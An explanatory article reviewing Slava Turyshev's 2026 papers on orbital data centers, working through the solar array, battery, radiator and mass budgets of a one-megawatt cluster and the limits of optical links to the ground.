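# Slava Turyshev's 2026 papers on the viability of orbital data centers

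## Orbital data centers and the case made for them up to early 2026

An orbital data center is a satellite or group of satellites carrying computers, whose computing power the operator uses or sells. Solar panels supply the electricity, radiators get rid of the heat, and radio or laser links carry data to and from the ground. In 2026 Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), wrote four papers on whether such satellites can work at the scale AI companies have in mind and whether they can pay for themselves.

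Every working satellite has at least one computer, but an orbital data center would have far more computing power. Turyshev measures this by IT power, the electrical power that reaches the computers, excluding what the pumps, radios and steering equipment use. He defines a node as one independently launched satellite with its own power, cooling and computers, and a cluster as a group of nodes working together. His reference node delivers 100 kW of IT power, and his reference cluster delivers 1 MW, equal to ten such nodes. This is small compared with the largest data centers planned on the ground. Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (2026) reports 15 to 20 announced US campuses of 1 GW or more, each equivalent to at least a thousand reference clusters.

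The case for orbital data centers also depends on what the computers are for. A satellite that photographs the sea could pick out the ships itself and send down only their positions, which saves most of the transmission. Turyshev treats this as space-native processing, which means computing on data that is already in orbit. Another use is edge computing on a communications constellation, where an operator could add computers to satellites it needs anyway. General computing for users on Earth is more ambitious, and the largest proposals are mostly of this kind. The customers and most of their data are on the ground, so the satellites compete directly with ordinary data centers and gain little from being in space except sunlight and room.

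### Why companies want to leave the ground

Turyshev starts with the electricity demand of data centers. US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that they would use between 325 and 580 TWh a year by 2028. The increase equals 17.0 to 46.1 GW of average load. A large nuclear reactor supplies about 1 GW, so even the low figure would require the output of about 17 more reactors within five years. Meeting the whole increase in orbit would take roughly 170,000 to 460,000 of Turyshev's 100 kW nodes, or somewhat fewer, because part of the load on the ground goes to cooling.

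National totals don't show the practical difficulty, which is getting power to a particular site. A new data center needs a grid connection, land, usually water, and the consent of the people who live nearby. According to Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*, local officials have begun to balk at approving new server farms for these reasons. A satellite needs launch and radio licenses, but not a substation or a zoning vote. Starcloud, a startup that builds orbital data centers, emphasized this in a white paper. Instapundit reposted the central passage in *WELL, THIS IS THE 21st CENTURY, YOU KNOW*, in which the company promises growth "without the physical or permitting constraints faced on Earth".

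According to Pueyo's *Can We Build AI in Space?* (2026), Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX launches rockets and wants to run computers in orbit, believes that AI companies will run out of available electricity within three years and that only those that move to space will be able to keep growing. There is also a military argument for orbital data centers. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (NSDPI, 2026), a University of Virginia study, values orbital computers partly for their physical separation from everything on the ground, which it suggests could outweigh their poor economics. It considers cost parity with the ground unlikely in the near term.

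Another argument is that solar panels produce more energy in orbit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the usual calculation in *Notes on Space GPUs*, written around an interview with Musk. Sunlight is about 40% stronger above the atmosphere. A panel on the ground averages only about a quarter of its peak output because of night and weather, while a panel in the right orbit averages close to 100%. Combined, these two advantages mean the same panel yields between five and six times as much energy in orbit. Pueyo estimates about five times as much, and Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates three to five.

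Even a factor of five would lower the total cost only modestly, because Patel estimates that energy makes up only about 15% of a data center's lifetime cost and chips about 70%. Free electricity would therefore save about 15% at most, and the operator would have to cover all launch costs out of that saving. This objection doesn't apply to Musk's forecast, which concerns power that a company cannot buy at any reasonable price. But his forecast depends on the shortage occurring and not being relieved from the ground. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google are all investing in nuclear power for their data centers, according to BGR's *The Physics Challenges Holding Back Orbital Data Centers*. Turyshev argues that the comparison has to use local figures for electricity price, connection delay and siting limits, which means the case for orbit could hold in one region but not in another.

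Patel also pressed Musk on failures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, something failed roughly every three hours. On the ground, a technician can swap the failed part. A 100 kW node in orbit could power about 140 such chips at 700 W each, and the same failure rate would mean one fault every two weeks or so, with no technician to fix it. Musk replied that most bad chips fail early, that a company can weed those out by running the chips on the ground first, and that the rest are reliable enough that servicing isn't an issue. He may be right, but he gave no failure rate for the remaining chips.

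### Sunlight, shadow and heat

Only certain orbits get near-constant sunlight. A satellite in low orbit circles Earth in about an hour and a half, and on most paths it passes through Earth's shadow each time. This period of darkness, called an eclipse, can last up to 36 minutes of a 97-minute orbit, according to *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026), an engineering study of running language models across several satellites. A satellite that computes through the eclipse needs batteries and extra solar panels to charge them. According to the study, these additions can make up about a third of the mass of the satellite's launched components.

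Most designers therefore choose a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. Cooper and Nikas (2026) explain how it works in *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame*. If Earth were a perfect sphere, an orbit's plane would stay fixed relative to the stars, so a plane that faced the Sun in March would be edge-on to it by June, as Earth moved round the Sun. But Earth bulges by about 21 km at the equator, and the pull of that extra mass slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit around Earth's axis. The rate depends on the orbit's altitude and tilt. At 600 km, a tilt of 97.8° to the equator (nearly over the poles and slightly against Earth's rotation) turns the plane by 0.9856° a day, the rate at which the Sun appears to move against the stars. The plane therefore keeps its orientation to the Sun. If the operator aligns it with the line between day and night, the satellite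 is always above places where the Sun is rising or setting, and its panels can receive almost continuous sunlight.

A satellite in a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit is almost always in sunlight, but not quite, because the orbit follows the Sun's average position. Over the year the real Sun moves 23.4° north and south of the equator, and the orbit is tilted about 8° past the pole. Near one of the solstices these two angles add up, leaving the Sun only about 58° above the plane of the orbit. A circular orbit stays clear of Earth's shadow when the Sun's angle above the plane is at least arcsin(R/(R+h)), where R is Earth's radius and h is the satellite's altitude. At 650 km this minimum is about 65°, so for part of the year the satellite passes through the shadow on every orbit. Cooper and Nikas's formula gives about 20 minutes of darkness per orbit at the worst point and roughly 340 hours over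 a whole year, or about 4% of the time. Fixed orbits can avoid eclipses altogether only above about 1,400 km.

At 650 km, a satellite can do without batteries for most of the year but not all of it, although both Patel and Pueyo count the absence of batteries among the main attractions of orbit. An operator could carry batteries for the remaining weeks, or switch the computers off in the dark and lose a few percent of their output, which only some customers would accept. The orbit also has a drawback for general computing, because it keeps the satellites over places where the sun is rising or setting, about a quarter of the way round the globe from users at noon or midnight.

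Data centers are hard to cool in orbit, even though space is cold. On the ground, a data center passes its heat to air or water, which carries it away. A vacuum contains neither, so it insulates like the gap in the wall of a thermos flask. SatNews' *The Economic Mirage* (2026) calls space "an insulator, not a coolant". The only lasting way for a satellite to shed heat is to emit it as infrared light, so it needs radiators, panels that warm up and give off that light.

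The heat a square meter of radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Starcloud's white paper advertises low coolant temperatures as a benefit of radiating to deep space. Low temperatures are possible, but they require a larger radiator. A panel at 300 K (27 °C) emits only 54% as much heat as the same panel at 350 K (77 °C), so it has to be nearly twice as large to shed the same amount. Designers therefore have to balance radiator size against chip life, because chips last longer when they run cool.

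### The proposals before April 2026

Google set out its plan, Project Suncatcher, in a November 2025 paper. The company wants to fly its own AI chips (TPUs) on a network of solar-powered satellites in a dawn-dusk orbit at 650 km. Google also tested the chips against radiation, which damages electronics in orbit. According to Patel's summary of the paper, they withstood nearly three times the dose expected over a five-year mission before showing permanent damage. That removes one common objection, at least for accumulated dose. The plan still depends on launch prices falling far below today's.

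SpaceX proposed the most satellites. In January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, for permission to operate up to one million of them as orbital data centers. The FCC accepted the application for filing, which opens it to review but is not a judgment on the engineering. If each satellite matched Turyshev's 100 kW node, the constellation would deliver 100 GW, more than twice the highest projected increase in US data-center load by 2028. However, one million is the maximum requested, and the application does not commit SpaceX to operating anywhere near that many.

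Starcloud launched its first satellite, Starcloud-1, in 2025 with an Nvidia H100 on board. The satellite weighs 60 kg, and in December 2025 the company used it to train NanoGPT, a very small language model, according to Introl's *Orbital Data Centers*, a vendor's guide. It has also run Gemma, an open model from Google. A modern AI chip can therefore do useful work in orbit. But a single H100 gives off less than one percent of the heat of a 100 kW node, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether large radiators work or how much they weigh.

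*The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (2026), in a survey of large space power systems, describes Starcloud's long-term plan for a 5 GW station with solar arrays measuring 4 km by 4 km. The power output is plausible, since about 21.8 GW of sunlight falls on 16 square kilometers above the atmosphere and good panels can convert the required 23% or so. The mass of the structure and its radiators is a harder problem. ASCEND, a European study, proposed a slower path, from 50 kW demonstrators to 1 GW facilities by the middle of the century.

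### Turyshev and his four papers

Turyshev came to the subject from outside the data-center business. JPL's *Curriculum Vitae of Slava G. Turyshev*, dated August 2025, lists his main fields as gravitational physics, high-precision spacecraft navigation and laser ranging. He earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Moscow State University in 1990, joined JPL in 1993, and completed an MBA in technology management at UCLA in 2003. Much of his recent work concerns a proposed mission to photograph planets around other stars by using the Sun's gravity as a lens. NASA's Innovative Advanced Concepts program funded that work through three phases.

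Turyshev's CV lists no work on data centers, but it includes laser communication, power transmission in space and long experience of judging whether unusual missions can work. He also spent years on a related problem, the Pioneer anomaly, a tiny unexplained slowing of two deep-space probes. He and his colleagues eventually traced it to heat that the spacecraft radiated unevenly.

Turyshev states in the acknowledgments of his first paper on orbital data centers that he did the work at JPL under a contract with NASA. He does not present the conclusions as NASA's position, and they are best read as one physicist's analysis. He calls the paper a technology assessment and says it is not advocacy.

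He submitted that paper on 29 April 2026 as a preprint, made public before journal review. It covers power, cooling, mass, data links and cost. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) followed on 31 August and covers robotic repair and replacement. *Power-Architecture Crossovers in Orbital Computing: Thermal, Radiation, and Lifetime Constraints* compares solar panels with nuclear reactors, and *Compatible Hardware Renewal in Orbital Computing Constellations: Performance and Lifecycle Cost* is about replacing aging chips. These last two were public by late November, when Universe Today, a space news site, covered the whole series, starting on 25 November with *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026).

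## April 2026: the power, cooling and mass of a one-megawatt cluster

In his April paper, Turyshev calculates how much solar array, battery and radiator the satellites need to support 1 MW of IT power. He then divides the total launched mass by the IT power that the satellites still deliver at the end of their lives to get the mass per kilowatt. Because 1 MW is 1,000 kW, each metric ton in this example adds 1 kg/kW.

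The rest of the satellite needs power too, and voltage converters lose some on the way to the chips. Turyshev accounts for both with an overhead factor, the total electrical load divided by the IT power. Operators on the ground use a similar ratio called power usage effectiveness. The base case has an overhead factor of 1.25, so 1 MW of computing requires 1.25 MW in total. If the converters were 90% efficient, for example, they would lose about 0.11 MW of the extra 0.25 MW, leaving 0.14 MW for the rest of the satellite.

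This factor scales the solar array, batteries and radiators. Stronger pumps, for example, need more solar panels to power them and more radiator area to shed their heat. A 10% larger load makes all three subsystems 10% heavier. Turyshev explains how to calculate the factor from its components but doesn't give values for them, so 1.25 is a planning figure. *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (2026), a study of small computing satellites in orbit around Mars, allows only 15% for the same purposes. Using 15% would make Turyshev's three subsystems 8% lighter.

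### The solar array

The array has to produce more than 1.25 MW. Some power is lost in the electronics between the panels and the main power line, some of the rest goes into batteries for use in the dark, and the panels weaken with age. Turyshev's formula for the power of the array when new is:

array power = P / (c × a) × [1 + (1 − s) / (s × b)]

Here P is the total load, c is the efficiency of the electronics, and a is the fraction of the array's original output that remains at the end of its life. s is the fraction of each orbit spent in sunlight, and b is the fraction of the stored energy that the batteries give back.

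The part in square brackets comes from an energy balance over one orbit. The 1 represents the power that the array supplies directly to the load in sunlight. During the sunlit fraction s of the orbit, the array must also collect the energy that the load will use during the dark fraction 1 − s. Dividing by b accounts for the energy lost in charging and discharging.

With the base-case efficiency of 0.92, the electronics raise the requirement from 1.25 to 1.36 MW. Turyshev sets s at 0.95 and b at 0.90, so recharging adds about 6% and brings it to 1.44 MW. He also assumes that the array keeps 85% of its output, so it must produce 1.69 MW when new, 35% more than the 1.25 MW load.

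Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 W to each square meter. Turyshev assumes that a square meter of array converts 22% of this, or 300 W, into electricity. The best space solar cells convert 30% or more, but an array converts less because it has gaps between its cells, runs warm and never points perfectly at the Sun. At 300 W/m², generating 1.69 MW takes 5,640 m² of array, an area Universe Today compares to an American football field.

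The array's mass depends on its specific power, the watts it delivers per kilogram. Turyshev uses 100 W/kg, which gives 16.9 t, and cites a range of 30 to 165 W/kg for spacecraft arrays. According to the power chapter of NASA's *State-of-the-Art of Small Spacecraft Technology* (2026, updated in May), solar-powered missions cluster around 30 W/kg whatever their size, and the maximum is 200 W/kg.

NASA also lists arrays that companies sell for small satellites. Most of the rigid panels are below 80 W/kg, while a few lightweight and flexible designs reach 100 to 140 W/kg. Redwire's ROSA, a flexible array, is listed at 100 W/kg, but for 1 kW of power. One of Turyshev's 100 kW nodes would need an array of about 169 kW. His assumption is reasonable for a good modern array, but it is about three times the power per kilogram of the arrays on most missions, and the listed products are far smaller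 than a node would need.

### Batteries

Batteries have to carry the whole load through each eclipse. Their mass is:

battery mass = P × t / (e × d × r)

Here t is the length of the eclipse, e is the energy that a kilogram of new battery cells can hold, d is the fraction of the cells' capacity that operators allow themselves to use, and r is the fraction of the original capacity left at the end of the mission. Operators don't drain the cells completely because deep discharges wear them out. Both fractions matter because a satellite that passes through the shadow about 15 times a day puts its batteries through some 27,000 cycles in five years.

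In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev considers an ordinary low orbit, where the eclipse lasts about 35 minutes and the load uses 0.73 MWh during it. With cells that hold 200 Wh/kg, a 60% discharge limit and 80% of the capacity left, each kilogram supplies only 96 Wh, so the batteries weigh 7.6 t without their casing, electronics or any backup. Casing alone can add substantially to that mass. NASA gives 150 to 270 Wh/kg for commercial lithium-ion cells, but nearly all the finished battery packs it lists hold less than 180 Wh/kg, and several less than 100.

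An ordinary orbit also requires a larger solar array. At 550 km, a satellite on a moderately tilted orbit may spend only 63% of its time in sunlight. By Turyshev's formula, its array would weigh 26.5 t instead of 16.9 t, because the satellite has to store far more energy in less time. The extra array mass and the batteries together add about 17 t per megawatt.

Because Turyshev chooses a dawn-dusk orbit, he sets the battery mass in his base case to zero. This is too generous, because he lists the longest eclipse in a 600 km dawn-dusk orbit as approximately zero, ignoring the seasonal eclipses of about 20 minutes. The base case does size the array for 5% darkness, which Turyshev describes as a margin for geometry and operations, but it includes no batteries to power the computers during that time, even though the formula assumes they run continuously.

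He corrected this in his later paper on power sources. According to Universe Today's *Should Space Data Centers Run on Solar Panels, Nuclear Reactors, or Both?*, he allowed for 21-minute eclipses and found that a 1 MW cluster needs 6.46 t of batteries to get through them.

### Radiators

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A laser link carries a little energy away as light, but Turyshev treats this as negligible. The radiators must therefore shed the full 1.25 MW, including the heat from the pumps and radios.

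The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the infrared power a radiator emits. A perfect emitter gives off σT⁴ watts per square meter, where T is its absolute temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273) and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The power rises as T⁴ because the number of photons emitted is proportional to T³ and their average energy is proportional to T.

A perfect emitter at 350 K (77 °C) would radiate 851 W/m². Turyshev multiplies this by an emissivity of 0.90, because a real surface emits less than a perfect one, and by a view factor of 0.85, because other parts of the spacecraft block some of the radiator's view of space. The result is 651 W/m², so shedding 1.25 MW takes 1,920 m² of radiator.

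The radiator's area equals the heat it must shed divided by the power it emits per square meter. That power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so warming the radiator by 10%, from 350 K to 385 K, shrinks the area by a factor of 1.1⁴, or 1.46, to about 1,310 m². But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, which limits how hot the radiator can run.

#### The limit set by the chips

Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the temperature must drop at every step on the way out. Turyshev counts four drops: through the chip's packaging, into the cold plate that carries coolant past it, along the coolant loop, and across the radiator panel. The chip's temperature is the radiator's temperature plus these four drops. He doesn't give values for them, but if they added up to only 20 °C, the chips would run at 97 °C with a 350 K radiator and 132 °C with a 385 K radiator.

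Chips that run hot leak more current, which wastes power and creates more heat. They also wear out sooner and have less margin for error in their timing. Turyshev notes that high-performance processors must stay well below the temperature that would destroy them, and that 350 K is already warm before adding any of the temperature drops. The factor of 1.46 therefore shows how valuable heat-tolerant chips would be, but designers can't simply assume that saving with current hardware.

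Engineers can reduce the temperature drop along the coolant loop by pumping the coolant faster, but this takes more power. To carry 1.25 MW while warming by 10 °C, a coolant with the heat capacity of water would have to flow at about 30 kg per second. Halving the temperature rise would require twice the flow and, if the flow is turbulent, roughly four times the pressure, so the pumps would use about eight times as much power. That power increases the overhead factor, so the array and the radiators have to be larger. A coolant that boils as it absorbs heat can carry the same heat with less flow, but the system is more complicated and has more ways to fail.

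#### Heat from the Sun and Earth

Radiators in Earth orbit also absorb heat. Direct sunlight may fall on them, Earth reflects more sunlight up from below, and Earth gives off infrared light of its own. Some heat also comes from the rest of the spacecraft. Turyshev combines all of these into one absorbed flux, q, and subtracts it from what the panel emits:

radiator area = P / (ε × v × σT⁴ − q)

The emissivity is ε and the view factor is v. In the base case, the absorbed heat q is 150 W/m², which lowers the net output from 651 to about 501 W/m² and raises the radiator area to 2,500 m², 30% larger than the ideal radiator.

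This result depends on keeping the panels out of direct sunlight. A surface facing the Sun that absorbs 20% of the light hitting it would take in 272 W/m², nearly twice Turyshev's allowance for all sources together. Designers can turn the panels edge-on to the Sun or shade them, which is easier in a dawn-dusk orbit because the Sun stays on the same side of the satellite.

Absorbed heat also makes the required radiator area more sensitive to temperature than a fourth-power rule would. In the April paper, Turyshev repeatedly describes the sensitivity as a fourth power, which is correct only when q is zero. He gives the full expression in the August paper. With the base-case values, the exponent is about 5.2, so a radiator 1% cooler needs about 5.2% more area. The following figures come from his formula with only the temperature changed.

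| Radiator temperature | Area with no absorbed heat | Area with 150 W/m² absorbed | Mass at 5 kg/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 3,560 m² | 6,210 m² | 31.0 t |
| 320 K (47 °C) | 2,750 m² | 4,100 m² | 20.5 t |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,920 m² | 2,500 m² | 12.5 t |
| 385 K (112 °C) | 1,310 m² | 1,560 m² | 7.8 t |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 1,130 m² | 1,300 m² | 6.5 t |

Keeping the chips cool with a radiator at 300 K would require two and a half times as much radiator area as in Turyshev's base case. The radiator would weigh 31 t, more than the base case's array and radiators combined.

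The radiator calculation also leaves out heat from the electronics between the array and the main power line, which are 92% efficient and lose about 0.11 MW. Turyshev sizes the array to cover this loss but sizes the radiators only for the 1.25 MW that reaches the main line. If the electronics shared the main cooling system, the radiators would have to be almost 9% larger, which would add about 1.1 t. Engineers might instead let some of this heat escape through the array's structure.

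The panel could be smaller, however, because the formula gives the area of emitting surface, and a flat panel has two faces. If both had a clear view of space, 1,250 m² of panel would provide the 2,500 m² of emitting surface. The weight saved would depend on whether the 5 kg/m² refers to the panel or to its emitting surface, which Turyshev doesn't specify.

#### The weight of the radiators

At 5 kg/m², the 2,500 m² of radiator weighs 12.5 t. The 5 kg/m² has to cover the panels, pipes, coolant, hinges and protection against tiny meteoroids and debris. Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 kg/m². The Mars study, *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers*, assumes 5 to 10 kg/m² for radiators and heat transport, so his base case is at the light end of that study's range.

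Protection against punctures matters more as radiators grow, because the expected number of hits rises with area and time in orbit. Suppose the 250 m² radiator of one 100 kW node had a 95% chance of completing its mission without a puncture. The chance that ten such radiators would all do so is 60%. If they shared a single coolant loop, one hole could disable cooling for the whole one-megawatt cluster. Turyshev therefore expects designers to divide large radiators into sections that can be shut off separately, which requires more valves, sensors and pipes.

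The International Space Station's main cooling system has six large radiators, which engineers designed to shed 70 kW between them, according to *Space Station Heat Rejection Subsystem Radiator Assembly Design and Development* (1995). A 1 MW cluster would have to shed about 18 times as much. Even one 100 kW node, with 125 kW of heat, would exceed the capacity of all six. The station's large radiators have also needed monitoring. In *ISS Radiator Face Sheet Anomaly Investigation and Return to Function*, Rodriguez and Morton describe how NASA had to investigate a fault in the outer sheet of a radiator panel after spotting it in images from September 2008.

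### The rest of the spacecraft

The array contributes 16.9 kg/kW and the radiators 12.5 kg/kW. With no batteries, the total is 29.4 kg/kW. Turyshev also calculates a lower bound of 22.8 kg/kW, which he calls the physics floor, by assuming perfect electronics, no aging and no absorbed heat. He bases his conclusions on the higher figure because no real satellite could reach the floor.

Eclipses raise the total from 29.4 t to about 40 t. In a 650 km orbit with 21-minute eclipses, the array must recharge the batteries in the remaining 77 minutes, which makes it about 3.9 t heavier by the April formula. The batteries add another 6.46 t. Universe Today reports 43 t for the array, batteries and radiators in Turyshev's later paper, so he must have changed some other inputs too.

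Turyshev groups everything else under fixed mass, including the structure, the steering and propulsion systems, the radios and lasers, the shielding, the wiring, and the computers with their mountings and cold plates. For a 100 kW node, the largest item is the computer packaging and the equipment that moves heat away from it, at 300 to 2,000 kg. The structure weighs 200 to 700 kg, propulsion and fuel 80 to 500 kg, and shielding up to 400 kg. Turyshev then adds 10 to 25% because spacecraft usually gain mass during development.

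For the headline result, Turyshev uses an illustrative fixed mass of 5 to 30 kg/kW. Adding this to 29.4 kg/kW gives 34 to 59 kg/kW, or 34 to 59 t for the one-megawatt cluster. This total doesn't include robots, spare parts or other repair equipment.

Turyshev's itemized budgets imply somewhat higher numbers. They give a fixed mass of 7 to 30 kg/kW for a single 1 MW satellite and 7 to 40 kg/kW for 100 kW nodes, the design he has in mind. With nodes of that size, the total would be 36 to 69 kg/kW. The heaviest entries in the node budget, with the full 25% margin, add up to about 4.9 t per node, well above the 4 t he gives as the upper end. The worst case is therefore higher than the 59 kg/kW in his abstract, even without batteries.

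He also works out a more specific example with 20 computing nodes and four gateway nodes, which handle the group's links to the ground. Each computing node has 1.5 t of fixed mass, or 15 kg/kW. The gateways and other shared equipment weigh 10 t, which adds 5 kg/kW when spread over the group's 2 MW. The total is about 49 kg/kW, or roughly 5 t in orbit for each 100 kW of computing power.

### Which assumptions matter most

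Turyshev gives a range for most of his inputs. The table shows how the 29.4 kg/kW for array, batteries and radiators changes when one input moves to either end of its range and the others keep their base-case values.

| Input | Base case | Range, worst to best | Result, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific power of the array | 100 W/kg | 30 to 165 W/kg | 69 to 23 kg/kW |
| Radiator temperature | 350 K | 300 to 400 K | 48 to 23 kg/kW |
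| Radiator mass per square meter | 5 kg/m² | 10 to 2 kg/m² | 42 to 22 kg/kW |
| Array output left at end of life | 85% | 75 to 95% | 32 to 28 kg/kW |
| Efficiency of the power electronics | 92% | 88 to 95% | 30 to 29 kg/kW |

The array's specific power affects the cluster's mass most. At 30 W/kg, the level of most past missions, the array alone would weigh 56 t and the full cluster 74 to 99 t. At 165 W/kg, the array would weigh about 10 t and the cluster 28 to 53 t. Mass varies with the inverse of specific power, so improving a poor array saves far more than improving a good one by the same number of watts per kilogram. At 165 W/kg, the radiators and the rest of the spacecraft account for most of the weight.

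The radiator's temperature and the fixed mass matter most after the array, and each can change the total by about 25 kg/kW. The choice of orbit changes it by about 17 kg/kW, as the comparison with an ordinary low orbit showed. Small gains in the electronics' efficiency have little effect by comparison.

If every input were at the best value in Turyshev's ranges and the overhead factor stayed at 1.25, the array and radiators would still weigh about 11 kg/kW, without a structure, engines or computers. BGR reports that SpaceX's May 2026 filing to go public includes a target of more than 100 kW of computing per metric ton, or less than 10 kg/kW for the complete satellite. To reach that, SpaceX would need hardware better than the best values in Turyshev's ranges, a lower overhead factor, or both.

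### From one megawatt to national demand

Turyshev uses 1 MW as a reference because it is easy to scale. The array, batteries and radiators all grow in proportion to power, so a 100 kW node needs a tenth of each, including 564 m² of array and 250 m² of radiator, which together have a mass of 2.9 t. He doesn't propose building the 1 MW cluster as one satellite. A single satellite of that power would have to unfold an array equal in area to a square 75 m on a side, and Universe Today points out that it would not fit inside many modern rockets.

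Large, light structures also bend easily. In the August paper, Turyshev notes that the frequency at which a long panel sways falls with the square of its length. A panel with ten times the area and the same shape is √10 times longer, so it sways ten times more slowly if its stiffness and its weight per meter stay the same. Slow swaying can interfere with the system that keeps the satellite pointed in the right direction.

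The main reason for using several nodes is reliability. If a single 1 MW satellite fails, the operator loses all its computing capacity, whereas a cluster of ten nodes loses 10% when one fails. But every node needs its own structure, propulsion and steering, so very small nodes are inefficient. The satellites in the Mars study, *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers*, carry only 5 kW of computers each but need 250 to 450 kg for communications, propulsion, steering, structure and avionics, which is 50 to 90 kg/kW for those items alone. Turyshev's 100 kW nodes are a compromise between duplicating too much equipment and losing too much capacity in one failure.

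Covering the projected growth in US data-center demand would take 170,000 to 461,000 working nodes of 100 kW each, not counting spares. Turyshev's later design has one spare for the first ten nodes and a reserve of 5 to 10% in larger groups, which would add 8,500 to 46,000 nodes.

At 49 kg/kW, the working nodes would together weigh 0.8 to 2.3 million metric tons, and a Falcon 9 could carry at most four at a time. Their solar arrays would cover 96 to 260 km². To complete the nodes within five years, manufacturers would have to finish 93 to 253 a day, each with more cooling capacity than the main radiators of the International Space Station.

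## April 2026: moving data between orbit and the ground

Besides power and cooling, an orbital data center needs a way to exchange data with its customers. Data centers on the ground use optical fiber, which works around the clock and in any weather, but a satellite needs a laser or radio link. It loses a direct link whenever it passes below the ground station's horizon. In his April paper, Turyshev estimates how much data such links carry on average and which kinds of computing fit within that limit.

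### Communication intensity

Some jobs need far more data than others for the same amount of computing. Turyshev measures this with communication intensity, the number of bits a job moves between orbit and the ground, in either direction, for each joule its computers use. Data that travels only between satellites doesn't count.

The highest intensity a satellite can support equals its link's average data rate divided by the average power of its computers. In Turyshev's example, a 1 MW node runs at 50% use, so its computers consume 500,000 joules per second. A link that averages 10 Gb/s carries 10 billion bits per second, or 20,000 bits per joule. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so the node can exchange 72 billion bits, or 9 GB, per kilowatt-hour of computing. A 10 MW node with the same link could exchange only 0.9 GB per kilowatt-hour.

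### From peak rate to sustained rate

In *Optical Ground Stations for Space Communications*, a separate paper from June 2026, Turyshev reports that the laser link on NASA's TBIRD mission reached 200 Gb/s from low orbit and delivered 4.8 TB in a single pass over a ground station. But one such pass a day would average only 0.44 Gb/s. This sustained rate, which includes the time when the link is slow or unavailable, is the one that matters to a data center.

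Turyshev calculates the sustained rate by multiplying the peak rate by four fractions. The table applies them in turn to links with peak rates of 100 and 200 Gb/s and a single ground station.

| Step | Fraction kept | 100 Gb/s link | 200 Gb/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time when a station is in view | 0.20 | 20 Gb/s | 40 Gb/s |
| Pointing, reconnection and coding losses | 0.70 | 14 Gb/s | 28 Gb/s |
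| Chance of a clear sky | 0.50 | 7 Gb/s | 14 Gb/s |
| Share of the station's time | 1.00 | 7 Gb/s | 14 Gb/s |

Pointing is difficult because the beam is narrow. By Turyshev's June figures, a laser with a 10 cm aperture lights up a circle about 19 m wide from 500 km away. An aiming error of 10 microradians, which shifts the beam by 5 m at that distance, reduces the received power by over 40%. Aircraft also interrupt the link. Tomaswick (2026) explains in *Space Lasers Are Fast, But Clouds Still Rule the Forecast* that a station has to switch off its upward laser to protect pilots' eyes whenever a plane passes overhead.

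More stations improve the chance that at least one has a clear sky. With four stations, each with an independent 50% chance, that probability is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. This raises the sustained rate to 13.1 Gb/s for the 100 Gb/s link and about 26 Gb/s for the 200 Gb/s link. Universe Today gives 13 to 26 Gb/s as the realistic speed of a 200 Gb/s link, but the lower figure is for the 100 Gb/s link. Eight stations would raise 13.1 Gb/s only to 13.9 Gb/s, because clouds cause little of the loss once there are four.

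Nearby stations often have the same weather, so Turyshev also gives a formula for the number of independent stations that a correlated group is equivalent to. With a correlation of 0.3, four stations are equivalent to about two independent ones, and the 100 Gb/s link averages 10.7 Gb/s.

For the last fraction in the table, the share of the station's time, Turyshev assumes that a station is always free when the satellite needs it. He calls this a substantive assumption. If 20 satellites needed four stations at once and each station could serve one at a time, each satellite would get at most a fifth of the time, and its sustained rate would fall from 13.1 to 2.6 Gb/s.

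The 20% visibility is also optimistic for a small network. At any moment, a satellite at 600 km is at least 10° above the horizon for only about 2% of Earth's surface, so it is in view of a typical station for about half an hour a day. Stations near the poles get more contact time, because a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit passes near them on almost every circuit. In the June paper, Turyshev assumes half an hour of contact a day per station and keeps 70% of the data after weather and other losses. With those figures, a 100 Gb/s link to one station would average about 1.5 Gb/s instead of 7.

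The April formula also overstates the benefit of extra stations. Four stations give a satellite four chances of a clear sky only if all four are in view at once, so they have to be fairly close together. Stations far apart give it more contact time, but each contact depends on the sky over a single station. The formula combines the good weather odds of a close group with the long contact time of a worldwide network. On the June figures, reaching 13 Gb/s with a 100 Gb/s link would take about nine stations whose contacts never overlapped.

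### Ground stations, relays and gateway satellites

Additional ground stations do more for reliability than for the average rate. Turyshev cites a German Aerospace Center study of networks in Australasia in which the chance of an outage was 6.4% with three stations and 0.02% with eight. But the stations are often idle and still have to be paid for. For planning purposes, he assumes that a 10 Gb/s station costs $2 million a year. Used for half an hour a day, it delivers about 575 TB a year at roughly $3,500 per terabyte. A single customer paying for eight such stations would spend about $18,000 per terabyte.

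An operator can instead buy relay service from a communications constellation. The computing satellite sends its data by laser, above the clouds, to a relay satellite. The constellation then passes the data along until one of its satellites can send it to the ground, usually by radio. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Orbital Data Centers Are Souped-Up Satellites*, this is likely to be the main approach for computers in dawn-dusk orbits. Starcloud has also chosen it and, according to Clubic's *Cette startup veut bâtir des data centers orbitaux connectés grâce aux lasers*, has ordered more than 50 laser terminals from SpaceX's Starlink network, two for each satellite. One terminal carries 25 Gb/s continuously over up to 4,000 km. That rate is about what Turyshev's 200 Gb/s ground link averages with four stations.

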